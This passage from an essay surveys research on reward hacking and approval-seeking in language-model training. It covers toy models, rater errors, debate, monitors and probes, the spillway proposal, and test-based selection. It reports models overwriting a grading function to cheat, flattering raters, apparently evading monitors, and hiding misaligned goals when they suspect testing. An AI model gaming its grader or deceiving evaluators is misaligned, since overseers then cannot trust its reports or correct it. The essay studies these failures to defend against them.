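Adding environments favors reward-seeking if reward-seeking transfers well between them and local skills don't. Each new environment then reinforces the same general tendency, while the model has to learn each local skill separately. In the essay, the "critical diversity" is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking prevails over local skills. This number is larger when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relationship is roughly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

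A simplified calculation shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose reward-seeking initially earns 0.5 more than the local skill in every environment, the gap closes by 1% per unit of time as the local skill improves, and the tendency to seek reward transfers perfectly between environments. Under the plain policy gradient, reward-seeking that starts in 0.1% of answers needs about 20 environments to reach half of all answers. If it starts in 0.01%, it needs about 200. With fewer environments, the local skills catch up before reward-seeking gets that far.

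This suggests that adding more kinds of task to training could increase the risk from rater errors, even if the percentage of wrong ratings stayed the same.

But the essay compares reward-seeking with a set of local habits, and honesty isn't a local habit. A model that answers truthfully in one setting can do the same in another without learning much more. One commenter concluded that working across many environments isn't what distinguishes reward-seeking, since arithmetic also generalizes well. Training in a variety of environments therefore gives approval-seeking a clearer advantage over local habits than over the intended values.

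Another commenter objected that the equations leave out the effort of reasoning about reward. If that reasoning still relies on the local skill to do the task, a model might do better by just improving the skill. In the toy model, *c* represents this effort, and a small value was enough to reverse the result. The essay acknowledges that a penalty on long reasoning could make reward-seeking less successful.

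*Physics of RL* acknowledges its other simplifications. It sorts answers into two types, treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, and adds up transfer from different environments linearly. It also assumes that getting better at a task in one way doesn't help with the other. The more realistic simulations include up to 10,000 environments, but they rely on a scale adjusted by hand, so the exact critical numbers mean little.

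The essay proposes testing the idea on language models by building tasks where reasoning about reward helps by a known amount and training a model to reason that way some of the time. Researchers could then compare the effects of reinforcement learning on one task and on many. Until such tests are run, the link between task variety and reward-seeking remains a plausible hypothesis.

### When the reward is almost always right

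In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved that a reward that is correct almost everywhere doesn't guarantee behavior that is correct almost everywhere. They studied agents that move between states, or situations, and observe a reward that may differ from the true one. The difference depends on the state, so it doesn't average out as random errors can.

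One result applies even when only two states have a wrong reward. Suppose there are 1,000 states, the agent can reach any of them and stay there, and at least half have a true reward of 0.5 or more. One state has the lowest true reward, 0.001, but appears to have the highest, 1. Another has a true reward of 1 but appears to have the lowest reward. The average error across all states is only about 0.002, but an agent that maximizes the observed reward will settle in the overrated state and receive 0.999 less reward at every step than it would in the best state.

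An agent that cares about the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence of it can do just as badly, because nothing it observes distinguishes the overrated state from a good one. The theorem describes a worst case, so it doesn't imply that two errors would usually be so harmful. But it does show that averaging the errors over all states can be misleading, because an agent can spend all its time in the state where the reward is wrong.

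A chatbot in training has less freedom than these agents. It can't choose its prompts, so it can't spend all of training with its most gullible rater. If 5% of prompts are exploitable, dishonesty on those prompts directly affects 5% of its answers. But it can answer each prompt in many ways, and a reward model may overrate an answer that nobody has seen yet.

Lukas Fluri and colleagues have proved that a low enough average error in a learned reward model guarantees good behavior. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic datasets on which a reward model can have that error and training on it still goes badly wrong. They found that similar problems can occur when developers penalize drift from the starting model.

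The strength of that penalty strongly affects how common a rewarded mistake becomes. Suppose a model gives a certain false answer to a prompt once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it 1 point above every other answer. A check of 1,000 answers would probably miss the error. With the penalty strength β of 0.25 used earlier, training that ran to completion would raise the false answer's share to about 0.5%. With β at 0.1, its share would reach about 69%. Developers therefore can't tell from an error's frequency before training whether it will stay rare or become dominant.

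### Mistakes that training never reaches

These results about the best policy assume that training finds it, which may not happen if approval-seeking is rare at the start. Suppose developers train a model on 100,000 prompts with eight answers to each, and approval-seeking initially accounts for one answer in 10,000, or about 80 of the 800,000. If 5% of the prompts are exploitable, about four of those 80 answers earn extra reward. If 0.5% are exploitable, the expected number is 0.4, and about two out of three runs would never reward approval-seeking for a mistake.

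*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, examines a similar problem. In its toy model, the push toward each behavior equals the behavior's probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. A "faithful" solution earns 0.8 on average because the AI being trained can't solve every task properly, while a "hacking" solution always earns 1.

If hacking and the faithful solution start out equally likely, training moves toward hacking. If hacking starts out rare, the model learns the faithful solution first, because that solution gets many more chances to be rewarded. Continued training eventually turns the model toward hacking. Stopping early could leave it faithful, but not reliably. When Geodesic simulated training on small samples of answers, the model in some runs happened to sample hacking early and learned it, even from starting points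 that were safe on average.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyzed a model in which a system chooses among fixed policies and training changes only how often it uses each one. They proved that with unlimited training, every policy with less than the highest average reward eventually disappears, however small its disadvantage. If several policies tie for the highest reward, those that started out more common pull further ahead, as long as a worse policy was present at the start. So even if honesty can at best tie with approval-seeking, a tie helps honesty when it is already more common at the start of training.

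The team also tested this kind of selection on a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They first trained it to answer about half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice correctly answered questions with one label and refused those with another, while Bob did the opposite. They then used reinforcement learning on 480 prompts that all had the label Alice answered. The model almost always became Alice, and its accuracy on questions with the other label fell from 40% to zero, although the underlying questions were the same. Selection can therefore need few prompts when the winning policy is already common and has an advantage on every prompt. Approval-seeking that gains from rare mistakes may meet neither condition.

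Learning to be honest can even make approval-seeking rarer before it can spread. Suppose a model answers honestly half the time, seeks approval in 0.01% of answers and fails in the rest. Honest answers get an average reward of 0.95, approval-seeking answers get 1 and failures get 0. Under Geodesic's update rule, by the time 99% of answers are honest, approval-seeking has fallen to about 0.002%. It still gets slightly more reward per answer, but honest answers were reinforced much more often early on. Starting from 0.002% instead of 0.01%, the plain policy gradient would take about five times as long to make approval-seeking common.

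Early penalties could have a larger effect. A model's first attempts to please raters may be clumsy and lose reward, even if better attempts would have gained it. Suppose approval-seeking loses an average of 0.05 per episode for the first 100 units of time and gains 0.05 afterward. In the first equation of the toy model, the share of approval-seeking falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 1.5 million before recovering. In a real run of 800,000 answers, however, the behavior might never be sampled again, so it couldn't recover. Developers could then see no exploitation in a long training run, even if many episodes were exploitable.

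Williams and colleagues' results suggest that developers shouldn't rely on this. Their method had no special way of searching for new behavior, and Llama's earlier safety training had left it with almost no problematic behavior in most of the tasks. It still learned harmful behavior within a few rounds when all users were gameable. The team was surprised, and suggests that the method was good at detecting which subtle changes to harmless answers raised the ratings. Users rated answers from 1 to 10, so a slightly more encouraging answer could get a slightly higher rating. The model didn't need to discover a complete harmful strategy by chance, as it would in the all-or-nothing examples. Flattery can also increase in small steps, so it may be easier to discover than a trick that works only when complete.

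A model might also try to exploit its grader more often in the episodes where doing so increases its reward. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a speculative 2026 essay, tries to explain why models still cheat on tests even though the share of exploitable environments is probably falling. One reason it gives is that developers favor tasks a model usually fails, because it learns the most from them. Honest attempts at these tasks earn little reward, so a successful trick adds almost the full amount. The essay also cites Anthropic's finding that something like desperation becomes active inside a model as it keeps failing, and that this state is linked to cheating.

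If attempts and opportunities do coincide, multiplying their average rates underestimates how often approval-seeking is rewarded. In the run of 800,000 answers, 40,000 were in exploitable episodes. A model that tried approval-seeking in 1% of those would be rewarded about 400 times even if it never tried elsewhere, compared with four times in the earlier calculation.

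## Can training tolerate rater mistakes?

Developers can't make ratings perfect, so a remedy has to work while some mistakes remain. It might reduce the number of episodes the model can exploit, lower the reward for exploiting them, or change what the model learns from them. Developers could also accept that some training will go wrong and try to limit the damage afterward.

### Better raters and later corrections

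The most direct remedy is to have better-informed people judge the answers. In her appendices on Cold Takes, Cotra imagines a model that answers questions from people who believe the Earth is flat, while people who know the Earth is round reward the model for honesty. Telling the flat-earthers what they want to hear would then lower its reward. Developers could create a series of such cases, in which sixth graders rate the model's conversations with third graders, ninth graders rate those with sixth graders, and so on. The hope is that the model would learn to always expect a better-informed judge.

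Cotra replies that a capable model would know there is a limit to how good its raters can get. It could always answer as if the best raters the company could employ were judging it, and be honest except where those raters would also be wrong.

So better raters may still be enough to stop approval-seeking, even though they don't make honesty the highest-scoring policy. If experts correct 45 of the 50 mistakes in the example of 1,000 episodes, the advantage of approval-seeking falls from 50 points to 5. In the earlier toy model, a tenfold cut was enough to make approval-seeking disappear if it also had a small drawback.

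The remaining mistakes will be the hardest to find. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts the same problem when AI agents do safety research. Cotra is more hopeful about changing what raters look for. Developers could teach raters to recognize manipulation and to reward honest procedures instead of good results.

Developers can also correct ratings later. If they discover that a rewarded answer was a lie, they can replace its reward with a large penalty. Suppose a successful lie gains 1 point and a lie that auditors catch loses 9. Lying then loses points on average once auditors catch more than 10% of lies, however often the original raters fell for them.

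But this works only if the model can't tell which lies the auditors will catch. Cotra expects that a capable model often could tell. It would then aim for the reward that stays on record after all revisions, and would still lie where nobody is likely to find out. Suppose the model finds a security flaw using hardware knowledge that it is fairly confident nobody at the company has. It can assume that the flaw isn't a trap, because nobody there could have set one.

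### Correcting for what raters believed

A rating based on a misunderstanding still carries information about what the rater wants. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to recover it by modeling what the rater believed. Evaluators praised the robot hand that only appeared to hold an object because they thought it was holding one, so a developer who knew this could reward real grasps.

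In Lang and Forré's theory, each episode ξ has features, such as truthfulness or supportiveness, with strengths λ(ξ). The vector *R* lists how much the rater values each feature. The rater sees an observation *o* and believes that the features have strengths ε(*o*). The episode's real value and the rater's feedback are then

$$G(\xi) = \langle \lambda(\xi), R \rangle \quad \text{and} \quad G_O(o) = \langle \varepsilon(o), R \rangle.$$

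Anyone who knows λ and ε can work out *R* from enough feedback and then calculate what each episode was really worth.

Suppose a rater believes that antibiotics cure flu. The rater gives 3 points to an answer that repeats this belief, because it seems true and supportive, and 0 to an answer that corrects it, because it seems neither. On a subject they understand, the rater gives 2 points to an answer that is true but unsupportive. This rater therefore values truth at 2 points and support at 1. By that standard, the correction should get 2 points because it is true but unsupportive, and the false answer should get only 1 for being supportive.

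Without the rating on the familiar subject, nobody could tell how many of the falsehood's 3 points were for truth. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs across all observations linearly cover the combinations of features that can occur.

The method changes what the AI learns from a mistaken rating, and in principle it works even if the rater is wrong every time. But it requires developers to know both which answers are true and what raters believe about them. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. They show that a looser model of those beliefs can replace an exact one under certain conditions, and suggest building it from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. The work is theoretical so far, and a wrong guess about raters' beliefs would add a systematic error.

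### Debate with a fallible judge

Debate aims to remove exploitable episodes by making mistakes easier to see. Two AI models argue opposite sides before a human judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Many versions break a hard claim into smaller ones until the judge can settle one directly. In 2022, Cotra doubted that anyone could break down a question like whether an action is honest and harmless into claims as simple as whether ice floats in water. She also noted that the only systematic study of debate she knew of, which used human debaters, concluded that the dishonest side often had a winning strategy.

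In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute assumes that a judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a statement and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may declare up to a fraction ε of all questions unreliable and replace the judge's answers to them with his own. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any set of errors of that size. An argument that rests on one common misconception would fail, because Bob could overturn the judge's answer on that point.

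A judge's error rate depends on which questions "all questions" covers. A judge who is wrong on 1% of everyday questions could be wrong on nearly every question in a debate if the debaters have learned to steer toward that 1%. Irving points out that developers can see which questions trained debaters raise. But they would still be assuming that the judge gets most of those right.

One commenter worried that Bob could defeat true statements too. Probably far less than 1% of all questions are about flu and antibiotics, so Bob could overturn every answer that Alice needs. (The commenter's own example was whether a particular computer program ever stops running.) The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare with the judge's. Others suggested using larger teams of experts where that helps, or raising ε until the debates stop producing useful work and then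 lowering it a little. The second approach finds the largest error rate that developers can allow for, which may be smaller than the judge's real one.

Judges' errors can also be correlated. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that existing forms of debate may not work because they lack a good way to combine correlated evidence.

### Rewarding a model for reporting flaws

Another idea is to reward a model more for reporting a flaw than for exploiting it. During training, the model could report that a task can be gamed and explain how. A correct report would earn perhaps 110% of the reward for passing. As proof, the model could submit two nearly identical answers that both deserve to fail, only one of which passes. AI judges would check the report, a person would confirm it, and developers would repair or remove the task.

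Rewarding models for reporting exploits makes exploitation relatively less rewarding at first and removes exploitable episodes over time. If a rejected report gets no reward, reporting has a higher expected reward than an exploit that is sure to succeed only when developers accept more than 91% of correct reports. Raising the reward for an accepted report to 150% of the exploit's reward lowers that threshold to 67%. A larger bonus also increases the incentive to make false reports, so developers would need to penalize them, for instance by including some tasks they know to be secure.

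Nobody has tested the proposal. It also suits faulty computer tests better than faulty human judgment, because a model can demonstrate that a bad program passes a test. A model reporting that raters will prefer a falsehood about antibiotics would have to convince a judge who may believe the same falsehood. Because reporting a flaw earns the most reward, a reward-seeking model would also report flaws as readily as an honest one.

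### A benchmark for catching reward hacking

*Steering RL Training* compares several remedies in the same setting. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard programming problems. A function called run_tests() graded each solution, but the model's code could replace that function with its own. The prompt named the function but didn't mention that it could be replaced.

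Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of answers. It found the loophole in every run without a remedy, usually after 80 to 100 training steps. By the end of these runs, it passed by cheating in about 79% of test answers, and in another 14% it replaced the function even though its solution was correct.

The team then added monitors that flagged cheating. In some runs, they gave flagged answers a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution. In others, they screened flagged answers out of the update. When the monitor was perfect, cheating fell to about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Both sets of models also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the team.

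A small amount of cheating remained under perfect screening because the model could still earn reward for correct solutions that also replaced the grading function, which it did increasingly often. Penalties discouraged cheating directly, and under them this habit grew little, if at all.

Imperfect monitors often worked too. The team trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It was right only about 80% of the time during training, but penalties based on it eliminated cheating in all three runs. A simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time did worse. Cheating averaged 15%, and the model learned to cheat in one run. An AI judge was right only about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of the cheating, and penalties based on it still gave some protection. When the team used the same judge for screening, the model learned to cheat in two of three runs.

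Less accurate monitors also flagged more innocent answers, which made the models worse at programming. At the same monitor strength, penalties hurt programming performance slightly more than screening did.

In most runs, cheating either stopped completely or ended at 40% to 60%, so an average over three runs can hide very different outcomes. The team found no statistically significant relationship between a monitor's accuracy and the final amount of cheating. Inoculation prompting, which permits the cheating during training, gave modest protection that varied greatly between runs.

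Some failures occurred because the penalty for cheating was too small. If a monitor catches 90% of cheating and the penalty equals the full reward, a cheating answer still earns 0.1 points on average. An honest attempt earns less than that if the model solves fewer than 10% of the problems, and false alarms lower its average further. Doubling the penalty would lower the average for cheating to −0.8. Screening can also fail when it removes so many answers that the few cheating answers it misses dominate an update.

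Some evidence also suggests that models learned to evade the monitors. In one run, answers grew unusually long, and the AI judge was less accurate on long answers. In runs where the model learned to cheat, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training, though there were too few such runs to establish the cause.

The benchmark is good evidence that training can tolerate an imperfect monitor, at least for a small model and one loophole. But the monitors had an easier job than people who rate chatbot answers, because the cheating was visible in the code. A monitor that shares the raters' misconception about antibiotics would catch none of the falsehoods they rewarded because of it.

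### A harmless motive for reward hacking

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (April 2026), by Anders Woodruff and Alex Mallen, proposes leaving the exploitable episodes in place and changing what the model learns from them. A spillway is the channel that safely releases excess water from a dam. Before reinforcement learning begins, developers would give the model a desire to score well on its current task. When the model exploits a flawed reward, training should then strengthen that desire instead of a more dangerous motive, such as a desire for long-term power.

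After training, developers satisfy the model's desire for a high score by telling it that it will get full marks whatever it does. It should then have no reason to cheat, and its other motives can guide it. For this to work, the model has to believe the promise and still want to help people. Woodruff and Mallen are unsure whether good motives would survive training, since the desire for a high score could by itself explain every rewarded action.

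If they do survive, the method might tolerate a very high error rate. *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”*, published in May 2026, used programming problems that each had a wrong test, so a correct solution never earned the reward. The researchers first trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents about an AI with the desired motive, then on 200 examples of that AI cheating because it wanted a high score. After reinforcement learning, the model cheated about 10% of the time when told that its score was guaranteed. Without the 200 examples, it cheated about 100% of the time.

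For comparison, models trained with the best general inoculation prompt cheated about 50% of the time in later tests, and those whose prompt described the exact trick cheated about 0%. The researchers caution that the comparison is unfair because the inoculated models had no preparatory training. The 200 examples also showed the same kind of cheating that the model would later use, and developers may not be able to predict what kind that will be. The experiment used only 10 test problems, and because every training task was flawed, it couldn't show whether the method preserves useful learning.

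The model also hadn't fully learned the intended motive. When its score wasn't guaranteed, it cheated even on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest solution would have earned a full score.

The proposal deliberately encourages a mild form of reward-seeking, which could make cheating more common during training. A model might also put in less effort once its score is guaranteed. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* says that satisfying such desires won't keep people safe indefinitely, because AI systems vastly more powerful than humanity would probably still take control. The method may also work less well for approval-seeking, since a guaranteed score doesn't guarantee that a user will like the answer.

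### When single errors cost little

Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* describes when a model can make mistakes without causing serious harm. A situation is low-stakes if people care only about average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. If the model answers an unfamiliar kind of question badly, developers can train it on those questions until it improves.

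He makes this precise by comparing the model with an aligned one over *T* decisions. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, and let *k* be the number of decisions made before developers can train on the result of one. The goal is to keep the total loss within

$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T}).$$

If the constant hidden in this notation is 1, ρ is 1 and *k* is 10, the limit is 1,000 after 10,000 decisions and 10,000 after a million, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Standard learning algorithms satisfy such a limit for simple, convex problems. Training a neural network isn't that kind of problem, but Christiano thinks it reasonable to expect something similar from neural networks.

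The argument depends on developers being able to measure how good each decision was. Christiano uses the low-stakes case to isolate the problem of finding a good training objective, so that case doesn't cover systematic rater errors. If raters keep rewarding the same falsehood, retraining will keep teaching it. If this bias loses 1 point on 1% of decisions, the loss from it alone reaches 10,000 after a million decisions. That equals the limit in the example, and from then on the loss grows faster than the limit.

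Low stakes also require that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or take resources from people. Even then, Christiano warns that things could get worse through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. The flattering GPT-4o update was fairly easy to reverse because users noticed it within days, but they might not notice a model that is wrong in ways they find convincing.

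### Rejecting models that fail a test

Developers can also keep some tests out of training and reject the models that fail them. Mallen argues in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that many unwanted motives would hurt a model's chances either in training or on these tests. For example, a model that pursues reward does well in training, but an honest test like the one described earlier may expose it, and developers can then reject it before release.

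*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses invented numbers to illustrate the benefit of checking models with a test without training them on it. Suppose 10% of a company's training methods produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned pass, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If developers instead train the model to pass, the chance would probably stay near 10%, according to the essay, because a misaligned model can learn to pass without changing its motives.

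Selection can therefore work even when most training runs go wrong, as long as some go right. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. Using several tests helps if their errors are independent. In the first example, adding a second test as good as the first raises the chance from 50% to 90%.

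One commenter doubted that the training methods would succeed or fail independently. If alignment is hard, they may all fail, and then no amount of testing will find a good model. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* also disputes the sharp division between training and testing, since ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment. It argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful when held back for testing.

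Mallen mainly worries that some misaligned models will pass the test. A model that wants to be released has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested. Suppose 10 of 100 models are aligned, 80 seek approval openly and 10 seek it secretly. If 90% of the aligned and secret approval-seeking models pass, but only 5% of the open ones do, then 9 aligned, 9 secret and 4 open models remain. The share of aligned models rises from 10% to 41%, but so does the share of secret approval-seekers.

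Repeated testing can make this worse. If developers keep changing the training until a model passes, they may teach it to recognize tests. Mallen thinks this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), he adds that repeatedly selecting against visible misbehavior favors models with longer-term goals, because such models have more reason to hide their goals.
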